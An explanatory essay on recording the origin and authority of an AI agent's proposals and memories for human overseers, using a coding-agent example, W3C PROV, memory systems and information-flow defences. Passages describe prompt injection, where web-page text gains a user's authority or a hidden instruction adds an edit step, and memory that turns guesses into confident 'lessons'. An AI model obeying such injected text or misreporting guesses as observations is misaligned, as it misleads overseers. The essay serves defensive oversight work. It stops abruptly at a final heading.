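# Recording where an AI system's proposals, tests and decisions come from

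## What a record of origin contains and why overseers need it

The provenance of an item is a record of the material that went into it, the process that made it, and the people or programs responsible. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard for describing provenance on the web, treats this record as a basis for deciding whether to trust a piece of information. Provenance has become a practical matter for AI because systems built on language models now propose changes to software, to their own instructions and memories, and to the tests that people use to judge them. Someone has to decide which proposals to accept, and can often learn little from a proposal's text about how it was produced.

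In an invented example, a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) maintains a web shop's software. It proposes raising the time limit on calls to the payment service from 30 seconds to 90. The maintainers see one changed number and the agent's comment that payments are timing out.

The agent may have read last night's error log and found 41 payments that hit the limit, in which case a maintainer can check the log. It may have read no log and written the comment because low limits often cause trouble in similar code. That is a guess, possibly a good one, so it makes sense to ask for a measurement. The agent may have copied the number from a web page about another payment service, in which case the maintainers will want to know who wrote the page and whether it applies here. Or the maintainers may have agreed last week that payment calls get 90 seconds,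 and the agent is applying that rule to a file that doesn't follow it. Then they have little to discuss except whether the rule covers this file.

An item in the record can have one of four origins. *Experience* is a recorded observation the system made through a tool, a sensor or a run. *Model generation* is content the model produced without an observation or an outside source that states it. *External suggestion* is content that a user, a document, a web page or another agent put forward. An *approved revision* is a change that someone with the authority to do so has accepted, in a stated version and scope.

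Approved revision differs from the other three origins in this list because approval is a status that people give to content, and the content still has one of those three origins. For example, one of the maintainers may have measured the 90 seconds in their rule, or the agent may have guessed it in an earlier proposal that they liked. A record therefore needs separate fields for origin and authority. With only one field, approval would overwrite the origin. When the maintainers accept a guess, the agent is allowed to apply it as a rule, but still nobody has measured it. An engineer who finds only the word "approved" six months later will reasonably assume that somebody has.

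### What the model receives

These distinctions are easy to lose because of how language models work. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set these weights in stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and gives it broad information. Post-training then refines it, for instance with further training on chosen examples or by rewarding desirable outputs. When someone uses the finished model, the network's layers process the text and compute intermediate numbers specific to it, called activations. The model generates its output using the weights, which come with no list of sources.

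A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) stresses that everything in the window arrives as a single stream, including the instructions, the user's messages, web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Role tags divide the stream by marking each stretch as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and appends the result to the stream, and the model continues from there.

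Long jobs overflow the context window. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, says that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and favours the newest material. In the shop, the error log may have dropped out of the window by the time the agent writes its proposal, while its earlier remark that payments are timing out is still there, with nothing to show whether the agent read that in the log or guessed it.

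Role tags are the closest thing to an origin label that the model's input normally has, but they also determine a message's authority. In the Model Spec, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic likewise wants instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs treated as information. The same applies to output from subagents, which are further copies of the model working under its direction.

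This makes sense for authority. The error log is the coding agent's best evidence, but it gives the agent no authority to make a change. A user's instruction to raise the limit may carry that authority even if it is no evidence that payments are failing. But the tag is a coarse record of origin, because it reliably records only the slot through which the text arrived. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply, and developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

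### From a log to provenance

Most agent software keeps a log, a list of events in order. Suppose the shop's log records that the agent opened the error log at 9:02, opened a web page about timeouts at 9:03, and proposed 90 seconds at 9:05. Every entry is correct, but a maintainer still cannot tell whether the number came from the error log or the web page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They represent a run as a graph in which each link has a type, such as "used", "generated" or "derived from", and they do not count one event following another as a link.

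An activity can use something without its result deriving from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used that paint, but people would not normally say that the painting derives from it. Similarly, an agent's output does not derive from a web page that the agent opened and ignored.

A record can correctly identify the source a proposal was derived from even if that source was poor. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. Checking whether the error log supports the claim that payments are timing out requires only comparing the log with the claim. Checking whether the log influenced the proposal requires removing the log, rerunning the agent and seeing whether the proposal changes. A page about the wrong payment service may have produced the number while giving no reason for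 it, and a monitoring chart that nobody opened may support the change without having influenced it. Software can automatically record that the agent opened a file, but it cannot record support or influence in the same way, because assessing support takes a judgment about content and establishing influence takes an experiment.

### What overseers do with the record

The most obvious use of a record of origin is to weigh evidence. The claim "Payments are timing out" is more credible when 41 log entries support it than when none do, and agents are poor at keeping track of how well their claims are supported. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that assume their stored memories are accurate without checking them. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), memory software rewrote casual, hedged remarks as confident, dated statements. The agent relied on how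 confident the statements sounded, regardless of their source, and in one example it granted access that nobody had authorised.

The record matters even more for authority, because the text of a request cannot show whether the sender had the authority to make it. Ye and colleagues point out that a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager and potentially catastrophic from a stranger, though the wording could be identical. A claim of authority inside the message does not establish that authority, which is why Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. The scope of a decision also matters, because approval of 90 seconds for payment calls does not cover database calls.

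An agent with a memory can also confirm its own guesses. If it guesses on Monday that the time limit is causing failures, it may store that guess, then retrieve it on Wednesday, reason from it and store a second note. By Friday two notes agree, and the guess looks well established. A report that is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false moves even odds to 3 to 1, and a second, independent report moves them to 9 to 1. A copy of the first report leaves them at 3 to 1. Two notes that come from one guess should hardly move the odds at all.

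*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) builds this rule into an audit of agent memory. The audit searches earlier interactions for support that a memory failed to cite, but it does not count earlier memories as independent evidence for claims from the same history. *MemGuard* (2026) calls the first step of the slide "spurious inference stored" and gives the example of a user's remark stored as "User has anxiety disorder". A rule against counting copies works only if the record shows which entries are copies.

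Overseers also need to know where a change came from to repair the faults it causes. Suppose the maintainers accept the change, and the shop's servers fill up with payment calls that hang for 90 seconds. If that number came from a web page, other changes may have come from the same page. If it came from the maintainers' rule, every file that follows the rule has the same defect. Recording the reasons for a conclusion also shows when to recheck it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested agents that recorded the reasons for each stored verdict. They were nearly as safe as agents that rechecked everything, with 37% fewer checks in the main setting, but only to the extent that they had actually recorded their reasons.

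Finding the cause gets harder when several parties had a hand in the result. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe components that each pass a safety review and cause harm only in combination. They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, given the same events without that party's decisions)

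If the servers had a 30% chance of clogging with the web page in the story and 5% without it, the page's author added 25 percentage points to the risk. The record separately lists what each party knew or should have known, because the scheme holds a party responsible only if it could have foreseen the harm.

The formula fails when either of two sources would have been enough. If two pages both recommended 90 seconds, removing one changes nothing, so both pages' authors score zero. Hu and colleagues also somewhat overstate their case when they call explicit provenance the only viable basis for responsibility. No record can contain the second probability, because it concerns events that never happened. They accept that investigators would have to approximate it by replaying runs with parts removed, which requires a good record.

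### Judging a proposal on its merits

One might object that a change's origin is irrelevant, because a good change is good whoever thought of it, and rejecting an argument for its source is a fallacy. On this view, the maintainers should test the 90-second limit and ignore where it came from.

A proposal's origin is irrelevant to its quality when a reviewer can check everything that matters. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds whether a mathematician or a model supplied the proof. More exactly, origin is irrelevant to quality if, once the reviewer has the result of the check, learning the origin would not change the probability that the proposal is good.

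Few proposals meet that condition, and the time limit does not. A test can show that the shop runs with a 90-second limit, but not whether payments were failing last night or how the payment service will behave in the Christmas rush. Reviewers take the rest on trust, and how much they trust it depends on the source. W3C observes, for example, that a calculation by an established software library may be more reliable than one by a one-off program. A reviewer with two hundred proposals will also check only some of them closely, and needs a basis for choosing which. A passing test is weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the test and the change.

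The objection also doesn't apply to questions of authority. Testing a rule can't show whether the maintainers agreed to it, because that is a fact about the rule's history. Still, the objection is partly right. A maintainer who rejects a well-measured change because a model wrote it is misusing the label.

### Source monitoring

Psychologists have long studied how people keep track of origins without a written record. In the standard account, *Source Monitoring* by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), people infer from a memory's qualities whether they saw an event, heard about it or imagined it, because memories do not normally carry a tag recording their source. According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and places, while memories of imagined events hold more traces of the effort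 of imagining. These qualities overlap, so people sometimes infer the wrong source. For example, people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. They mistake their own conclusion for something they heard, which is much the same error as storing an inference as a fact.

Language models receive input with tags that mark its source. But Ye and colleagues found that models rely largely on how a passage sounds, so text that sounds like a user can gain a user's authority even when it comes from a web page.

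The human overseer's memory is not a reliable record either. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later where each idea and sentence had come from. Mixed work was the hardest to attribute. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. (A drop in odds of that size would reduce 95% accuracy to about 49%.) When the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. A maintainer who edits an agent's proposals all day is normally doing mixed work, and a week later is likely to be both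 wrong and fairly confident about who first suggested 90 seconds.

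## Labelling each item when it is written

Neither an agent's context window nor a maintainer's memory reliably preserves where the 90 seconds came from, so a person or program has to record it during the work. W3C's PROV model is a widely adopted format for such records.

### The PROV model

W3C builds a record from three types of thing. An *entity* is something whose history one might want to know, such as a file, a web page, a car or an idea. An *activity*, such as editing a file, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The word is broader here than in "coding agent" because it also covers people and organisations, such as the shop's maintainers.

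Relations link these things. If drafting the proposal is an activity, then the drafting "used" the error log, and the proposal "was generated by" the drafting. The proposal "was derived from" the log only if the log helped to shape it. W3C defines usage as the moment when an activity begins to use an entity, and generation as the moment when a new entity is complete. Recorded times can therefore rule out some sources. If the agent finished the proposal at 9:05 and opened a web page at 9:06, the proposal cannot derive from that page. If the agent opened the page earlier, the times still don't show that the page had any effect.

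W3C also requires an entity to have some fixed aspects, so the settings file with a 30-second limit and the same file with a 90-second limit are best treated as two entities, the later one a "revision" of the earlier. A record that pointed only to "the settings file" would point to different contents after the next edit. Web pages change too, so the record should include a copy of the page as the agent received it.

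PROV dates from 2013 and has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. Each call to a model is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. Running a tool is another activity, linked to any model calls that informed it. The prompt, the response and the resulting decision are all entities, so each can have its own history. A programmer adds one line above the code of each tool and routes model calls through a small piece of software. The system then stores the tool's inputs and outputs, the full prompt and response, and the model's name, provider and settings.

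Souza and colleagues apply this to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer of metal, a physics simulation tries out settings for the next layer, a scoring routine rates the results, and a language model picks a setting. The model also receives its earlier decisions as input, so one bad choice can affect many layers. A researcher can use the graph to trace a faulty layer back through the decisions and prompts to the original sensor readings. This was a preliminary demonstration, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

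The graph shows what went into the model's prompt, which may include scores, earlier decisions and guidance from a user. It doesn't show whether the model followed the scores or the guidance when it decided. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, says a record of such a decision should include at least the model's version, the state of its input, the rule or threshold it applied, and the option that resulted. If the shop lets agents propose a new limit once 20 payments have hit the old one in a night, the record should include that rule.

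### A record for the time limit

The table below gives two records for the same change. In one case, the agent read the error log. In the other, the shop's support manager told the agent in a message at 8:55 that customers' payments kept failing, and asked whether the payment service could have a minute and a half. Both times, the agent proposed 90 seconds, with the comment that payments were timing out.

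| Field | The agent read the log | The support manager suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Proposal 12, version 1: payment time limit from 30 to 90 seconds | The same |
| Origin of the idea (a longer limit) | Model generation, prompted by the log | External suggestion: message of 8:55 |
| Origin of the number (90) | Model generation | External suggestion: message of 8:55 |
| Origin of the claim (payments are timing out) | Experience: 41 entries in the error log | Model generation: the message mentions only failed payments |
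| Origin of the wording | Model generation | Model generation |
| Material used | Error log and settings file, with stored copies and times | Message and settings file, with stored copies and times |
| Process | Model version and settings, prompt, response, time of completion | The same fields |
| Responsible | Coding agent, on behalf of the maintainers | Coding agent, on behalf of the maintainers; support manager for the idea |
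| Source of the labels | Software for material and process; the agent for origins | Software for material and process; the agent for origins |
| Authority | Proposed, awaiting approval | Proposed, awaiting approval; the support manager cannot approve it |

Even when the agent has read the log, only one of the four origins is experience. The log shows that 30 seconds was too short for 41 payments, but it doesn't show that 90 would be enough. The payments might have needed 40 seconds or might never have finished. The 90-second figure is a guess based on a measurement, and labelling the whole proposal "experience" would make the guess seem as well supported as the measurement.

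If the manager suggested the change, the claim about timeouts needs the most scrutiny, because the manager reported the failures but the agent supplied the cause. Expired cards would also make payments fail, and a longer time limit would not fix those failures.

In W3C's notation, the core of the manager's case looks like this:

```
entity(message-31)
entity(proposal-12)
activity(drafting-12)
used(drafting-12, message-31)
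wasGeneratedBy(proposal-12, drafting-12)
wasDerivedFrom(proposal-12, message-31)
wasAttributedTo(message-31, support-manager)
wasAttributedTo(proposal-12, coding-agent)
```

Software can write every line automatically except the one that begins with "wasDerivedFrom". W3C leaves open how anyone should establish a derivation.

### Choosing the unit

The records above divide one small change into four parts, which would be too much detail for most of what an agent writes. Wang and colleagues list the possible levels of detail, from coarsest to finest: a whole run, single steps, tool calls, the values passed to a tool, individual claims and single tokens. A record of the whole run is enough for a rough audit. Software that blocks unsafe actions needs the source of each value, and fact-checking needs the source of each claim. Token-level records are the most detailed and take the most resources.

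Programmers usually save their work in commits, sets of changes with a message attached. Suppose the agent's commit contains the new time limit and 300 lines that it merely reformatted. Labelling the commit "AI-generated" is accurate but doesn't help a reviewer find the one number that could break the shop. Labels on lines would single out the number, but no line contains the idea of waiting longer, which came from the support manager. This is a good reason to record the idea as an entity with its own entry, as PROV allows.

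A workable rule is to split an item wherever a reviewer would treat its parts differently. A reviewer would need a measurement to check the number and the log to check the claim. The wording of the comment needs neither, so dividing it further would add work without changing anyone's decision.

The same rule helps with mixed origin. Separate labels for idea, claim and wording avoid having to weigh these against each other. A single "mixed" label for the manager's case would fit almost everything that people and agents do together. Recording the larger contributor or a percentage doesn't help either, because the model wrote the entire proposal but contributed almost no ideas beyond the doubtful claim about the cause. If a maintainer later changes 90 to 60, the revision gets its own record with a link to the old one, and the agent's version keeps its original labels.

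### Instrumented, declared and inferred labels

A label's reliability depends on how it is assigned. Wang and colleagues classify the links in a record by how they are made. The software around the agent writes *instrumented* links as events occur. The agent states *declared* links, for instance by citing a source. A person or a model assigns *inferred* links afterwards, by judging the evidence. A further category covers links that software computes from the rest of the graph. The same terms apply to origin labels, and to human authors as well as agents.

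A typical record mixes instrumented items with declared or inferred ones. For example, the fact that an agent opened a log is instrumented, while the judgment that the log supports a claim is declared or inferred. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against giving one accuracy figure for a whole record. If software correctly logs 950 file reads and an agent gets all 50 judgments about support wrong, the record is 95% accurate but useless for deciding what to believe.

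Instrumented labels go wrong when information enters by a route that the software does not distinguish. If the support manager pastes in a paragraph from a web forum, the software records it as a message from the support manager. In PROV-AGENT, a tool does not produce the usual entry if a programmer forgot to mark it. Software can also label an external suggestion as an observation. When an agent fetches a web page that recommends 90 seconds, it has observed that the page contains the recommendation, but the recommendation is still an external suggestion. A developer can set a label for each tool, so that web searches return external suggestions and monitoring tools return experience. Even then, an error log labelled as experience may contain text that a customer typed.

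Instrumented records also include too much, since they list every file the agent opened, whether or not it affected the result.

Declared labels depend on an author who may be mistaken, careless or dishonest. Wang and colleagues consider them the weakest of all, because an agent can cite a source that does not support its claim. They put an agent's stated reasoning in the same category, since it is more text from the model, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. When the agent writes "based on the error log", it declares a source, which the maintainers can partly check against the instrumented record. If the software has a complete list of the files the agent opened and the log is missing from it, the declaration is false. If the log is on the list, the declaration may be true.

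The accuracy of inferred labels depends on what evidence survives. The text of an item is poor evidence on its own. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people identified AI-generated text with 50% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. A judge who also has the prompts and tool results can do better, and can sometimes rerun the agent without one of its sources. Wang and colleagues point out that claims about responsibility normally need this kind of inference.

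It makes sense to have software record what it can, ask the author to declare the rest, and infer labels only for disputes and spot checks. Each label should include a note of how it was obtained, as in the table.

### Declared labels in code and mathematics

In *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, Spinellis (2026) proposes a set of tags for the end of a commit message. They record the tool, the model, a summary of the task, the prompts and, optionally, the responses. An "AI-Role" tag takes values such as code-generation, bug-fixing or design. In the sample entry, a developer asks OpenAI's Codex to add a small space below a page title and then to increase it. The entry therefore shows that the idea came from the developer and the code from the model, although no tag is specifically for recording where ideas come from.

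Spinellis wants the tags to help reviewers, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes, and to help trace problems that surface long afterwards. The tags describe a whole commit, so they do not identify which lines the model wrote. No tag records the files or web pages that the tool consulted, so the tags cannot be used to separate experience from model generation unless the prompts or responses happen to show the difference. Developers may also forget to add the tags, so Spinellis asks that bots add them to all their commits automatically, which would make many of the entries instrumented.

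Mathematicians and computer scientists have begun to declare how AI contributed to their proofs, but the level of detail varies widely. *Pairwise Reconnection for Cost-Distance Steiner Trees* (2026), a November paper on designing networks, separates the author's contributions from the model's, idea by idea. The author had already improved on an earlier algorithm in a master's thesis, and gave the thesis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol while preparing the paper. The model suggested replacing one component with a formulation similar to the one in the published version. This change, combined with ideas from the thesis, simplified the analysis and improved the result. The paper also lists the parts that came from the author alone, including the matching construction and the lower-bound examples. A separate sentence describes the model's help with editing and deriving inequalities.

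*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another November paper, uses a coarser label. The paper is about spanning trees, which are networks that connect a set of points without loops. The authors name two theorems whose underlying ideas they developed "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". Readers can tell which results have a mixed origin, but not who contributed what. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) names four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and describes their role as "writing assistance", which is a good label if they did nothing else.

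All three papers also state that the authors verified the AI-assisted content. Readers can check the proofs themselves, so these labels matter mainly for deciding who deserves credit.

### An inferred label for a company's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) infers labels for a very large body of work. The company used its own models' ratings to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the estimate draws on Slack messages and other internal documents, and uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human in the loop). By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

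Anthropic has a clear reason to use inference here. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that is more work than people could label by hand.

"Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. At AL3, AI may still do large portions of the task, but under close human direction. Neither level depends on who had the idea. If the support manager asks for a longer time limit and an agent does everything else, the work could count as AI-led although the idea came from a person. So the 26% is an estimate of how much of the work Claude did with little direction, not of how many of Anthropic's research ideas came from Claude.

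The estimate has the usual weaknesses of inferred labels. Employees wrote their Slack messages to get work done, so a decision two engineers made over lunch may have left no trace. The raters are also Anthropic's models, which might systematically overrate or underrate Claude's part. The rise since February is more trustworthy than the exact level, because a constant bias would have affected both months. One could measure the errors by having engineers label a random sample of tasks on the day they do them and comparing those labels with the models' ratings.

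### Why the label cannot wait

People who label their work later have to rely on memory, and an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues shows how this goes wrong. Each participant gave five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and later wrote a sentence about each idea. Participants could use a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in a two-by-two design where everyone produced items of all four combinations.

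When participants were supposed to use the chatbot, the researchers' software only let them paste in the chatbot's text and delete parts of it. When they were supposed to work alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. These restrictions gave the researchers a label for the source of every idea and sentence, so they could check what people remembered against the labels.

About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had not written. For each sentence they recognised, they answered whether they had used AI for the underlying idea and for the sentence itself, and how sure they were. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the session would test their memory of the earlier work. The researchers' statistical model gives these rates of correct answers:

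| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The odds of naming an idea's source correctly fell by 95%, from about 12 to 1 to 0.6 to 1, as accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 37.7%. The odds of naming a sentence's source correctly fell by 65% when only the idea came from the chatbot and by 63% when only the sentence did. Accuracy fell much less when the chatbot supplied both the idea and the sentence than when it supplied only one.

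People were right 37.7% of the time, and guessing would have been right about half the time, so their errors were systematic. When they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered it as their own.

Asking people how sure they are would not identify the errors. Average confidence about the source of an idea was 80 out of 100 in both mixed conditions, compared with 85 when people had worked alone. In the mixed conditions, people were about as confident when they were wrong about an idea's source as when they were right.

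These percentages probably won't carry over exactly to a software team, because the study did not test programming, the tasks were short, there was only one chatbot, and participants had no chat history to consult. Participants also saw their sentences again but not their original ideas, which may partly explain why they did worse on ideas. Still, the errors were concentrated in mixed work, where a declared label is most needed and a good one requires the most detail.

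Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure cannot depend on memory alone and may require the system to log interactions. Documents from the time can also help. The Steiner-tree paper could cite a thesis that predated the model's suggestion, which is much better evidence than a memory of having had the idea first.

An agent should declare its sources in the same step in which it writes the proposal, while the log is still in its context window. Three hours later, the log may be gone, and the agent will have to work out a plausible source from whatever remains. The maintainers should likewise mark whose idea a change was when they accept or rewrite it, since adding a few words at that point takes little effort.

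Some labels will be missing anyway, so the record needs an "unknown" value. A form that offers only real origins will push people and agents to guess. If someone reconstructs the origin later, they should mark the new label as inferred and record its date and the evidence for it. PROV supports this by allowing a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, to be an entity with its own author and creation time. A maintainer can then tell a label that the software wrote at 9:05 from one that a colleague worked out the following month.

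## Keeping the label through memory, summaries and delegation

A label that the software wrote at 9:05 is useful only if it is still attached when somebody relies on the item. Agents constantly turn what they read into summaries, stored memories and messages to other agents. Each of these is a new text written by the agent, so unless the software copies the old label over, the new text's record begins with the agent and omits the earlier source.

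### How a web page becomes a lesson

Suppose that in March the coding agent opens a web page that recommends a 90-second limit for a different payment service. The table traces this advice through four steps. The third column gives the software's label for each text, which is based on where the text most recently came from. The fourth column gives the label that a full record would support.

| Step | Text | Label from the latest source only | Label with the history kept |
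|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens the page | "We recommend 90 seconds for calls to this service" | External suggestion | External suggestion: web page |
| 2. The context window fills up, and the model summarises the session | "Payment calls need 90 seconds" | Model generation | Model generation, derived from the web page |
| 3. Memory software stores a line of the summary | "Lesson: payment calls need 90 seconds" | Agent's memory | Model generation, derived from the summary and the web page |
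| 4. In April, the agent retrieves the line for a new task | "Lesson: payment calls need 90 seconds" | Experience | Unchanged: no one has observed anything about payments |

Each label in the third column has some basis. The model did write the summary, and in April the agent did observe that its memory contained this lesson, but that observation was about the memory, not about payments. The wording also changed from "recommend" to "need", and the summary omitted the fact that the page was about a different service. By April, nothing in the text would lead a maintainer back to the page.

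*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested how much of an item's history survives a summary. A model had to recover the exact set of records behind the second of two corrections, in a history about four times as long as its input limit. When it was given another model's summary, it succeeded in 1, 7 and 0 of 40 runs, depending on which model wrote the summary and how long it was. When it was given records that software had extracted from a ledger, it succeeded in all 40 runs each time. It did equally well when the same records were rewritten as prose, so the format made no difference. However, the summaries had only 400 or 800 tokens, while the ledger extract had about 5,600. The test therefore shows that short summaries lose this information, but does not show that longer ones would.

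### The inheritance rule

Information-flow security, the study of which data may affect which actions, has a standard rule for derived items. A new item inherits the origins of everything that went into it, and it is trusted no more than its least trusted input. If an agent makes item y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then:

origins(y) = origins(x₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(xₙ)

trust(y) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

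If the shop gives web pages low trust and its own monitoring high trust, the summary in step 2 gets low trust, and so do the memory and anything the agent later bases on that memory. The software also adds "model generation" to the list of origins, since the model produced the wording, but the web page stays on the list however confident that wording is.

Deciding what counts as an input is harder. Since a log doesn't show which pages influenced a summary, a cautious system counts everything in the context window, and low trust spreads quickly. If 5% of stored items have low trust and each summary draws on 20 items at random, only 36% of summaries (0.95²⁰) will avoid the low label. A summary of 20 such summaries draws on 400 items, and almost no summaries of that kind will avoid it. Soon nearly everything in the agent's memory has the lowest label, and a maintainer can no longer use the labels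 to tell a measured number from a copied one. The list of origins has a similar problem, since a list of 300 sources may be accurate but is too long to be much help.

Recording inputs for each claim, instead of for the whole summary, slows this down. Raising a label that is already low still requires new evidence.

The agent could get that evidence from a fresh observation. For example, it could time a thousand calls to the shop's own payment service and find that the slowest successful one took 41 seconds. This result counts as experience even though the web page prompted the test, because the page doesn't affect how fast the service responds. The result should get its own entry, linked to the old note, which keeps its low label. The measurement would also suggest that 90 seconds is more than the shop needs.

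The other way to raise the label is a human check, which security engineers call endorsement. A maintainer might read the page and confirm with the payment company that the advice applies. The record should give the maintainer's name, the date and exactly what they checked, because confirming who wrote the page doesn't confirm the number. Approving the change isn't enough to raise the label, nor is agreement from a second model that saw only the same note.

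### CaMeL and Fides

The research systems CaMeL and Fides apply rules of this kind to agents. Wang and colleagues trace the approach to 1970s work on secure information flow.

CaMeL separates an agent's control flow (which steps it takes) from its data flow (which values pass between the steps), and restricts how outside data can affect what the agent does. If a maintainer asks for a summary of advice on time limits, a web page can supply text for the summary, but an instruction hidden in the page should not be able to add a step that edits the settings file.

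Fides attaches two labels to data and enforces them while the agent runs. The confidentiality label limits who may receive the data, and the integrity label is the trust level in the rule above. A shop could use such labels to let its agent summarise a low-integrity page but not copy a number from it into the payment settings.

Developers can also enforce labels outside the agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a system built at Brown University that sits at a gateway between agents and tools. SAMOS intercepts every call made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and applies security policies to it.

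Such systems can block a dangerous flow without judging whether the advice is good. But Wang and colleagues find that tracking is still difficult with summaries, paraphrases and merged memories, where influence persists after the original words are gone. They also find that the trackers they reviewed identify how the current run uses a memory but not where it came from. The page's advice took three weeks to become a lesson, so a tracker that starts afresh in April would miss most of the advice's history unless the memory itself carries a label.

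### Memory that keeps its sources

Wang and colleagues recommend that a memory distinguish four kinds of content, which in the shop might look like this:

- A raw observation is the stored copy of the error log.
- An extracted fact is "41 payments hit the limit last night".
- An inference is "the limit is too short".
- A revision is "the limit was too short until the payment company's upgrade in May".

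Each entry should separate observations from inferences, so that a maintainer can withdraw an inference and keep the observation. It should also include its source, time, author and supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, and its earlier versions. All the memory systems in the survey at least partly supported recording what they wrote and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicts between memories or checked memories against evidence.

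*Agent Zero Memory*, by Zhu and Wu (2026) of the company Zero Labs, describes a commercial design that comes closer. Every item has an origin type, a creation time that no one can change, and a pointer back to the raw conversation or file, through intermediate summaries if necessary. One of the five origin types is for inferences. The system adds new events to a timeline without overwriting old ones, and it keeps facts from the user's own notes in a separate store that inferences cannot enter. When it answers a question, it may cite only items it opened during the search, and it must decline to answer if they don't support every claim.

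Software can require the system to open what it cites, but it can't ensure that the cited item supports the claim, so Zhu and Wu go too far in arguing that this design makes fabrication structurally impossible. Using the design, the system answered 95.6% of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two standard tests of long-term memory. Each score is about one percentage point above the best earlier result. Both tests score the answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the recorded origins are right.

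Zhu and Wu also compare how rival products handle updates. Mem0 overwrites or deletes the old value and loses its source. Memobase deletes the raw messages after processing them. Zep marks outdated facts as invalid but keeps them, with links to the conversations they came from.

### Testing whether a memory keeps its source

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) adapts psychology experiments on human memory into MemProbe, a test that examines more than the final answer. Each of its 56 episodes establishes a fact and then challenges it, for example with a reliable correction, a rumour or an assistant's mistaken remark. The test then asks for the current value, the earlier value, the source of the information and the order of events.

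Ding and Wu ran six memory systems and had the same model answer from what each one returned. For comparison, the model also answered from the full transcript. They then sorted the errors about sources by hand, according to whether the returned memory lacked the source or the model failed to use a source that was there.

| What the model received | All questions correct | Source and conflict questions correct | Errors: source missing | Errors: source present |
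|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 88.8% | 66.1% | – | – |
| A-MEM | 88.4% | 64.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 64.5% | 1 | 9 |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 46.8% | 10 | 9 |
| Graphiti (Zep) | 62.5% | 41.9% | 11 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 33.9% | 13 | 9 |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 17.7% | 20 | 7 |

The last column hardly varies, so the differences between systems come mainly from lost sources. The systems that compressed their memories most lost the most sources. But the model also got a third of these questions wrong even when it had the full transcript, so preserving a label does not guarantee that the model will use it.

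Zep's result is interesting because Zep is designed to keep links to sources. Ding and Wu counted a source as lost if the system didn't return it, and a model can't use a link that stays in the database. Software should therefore return the label with the memory.

The better systems treated reliable and unreliable sources differently. A-MEM answered 91.1% of questions correctly in episodes where it should have accepted an update, and 85.7% where it should have kept the old fact. Cognee was more conservative, with 75.0% and 88.4%. Mem0 did badly at both, with 28.6% and 54.5%. When a second model answered from the same memories, scores mostly fell but the ranking barely changed. The test is small, and a language model wrote part of the dialogue, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

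### Whether provenance improves retrieval

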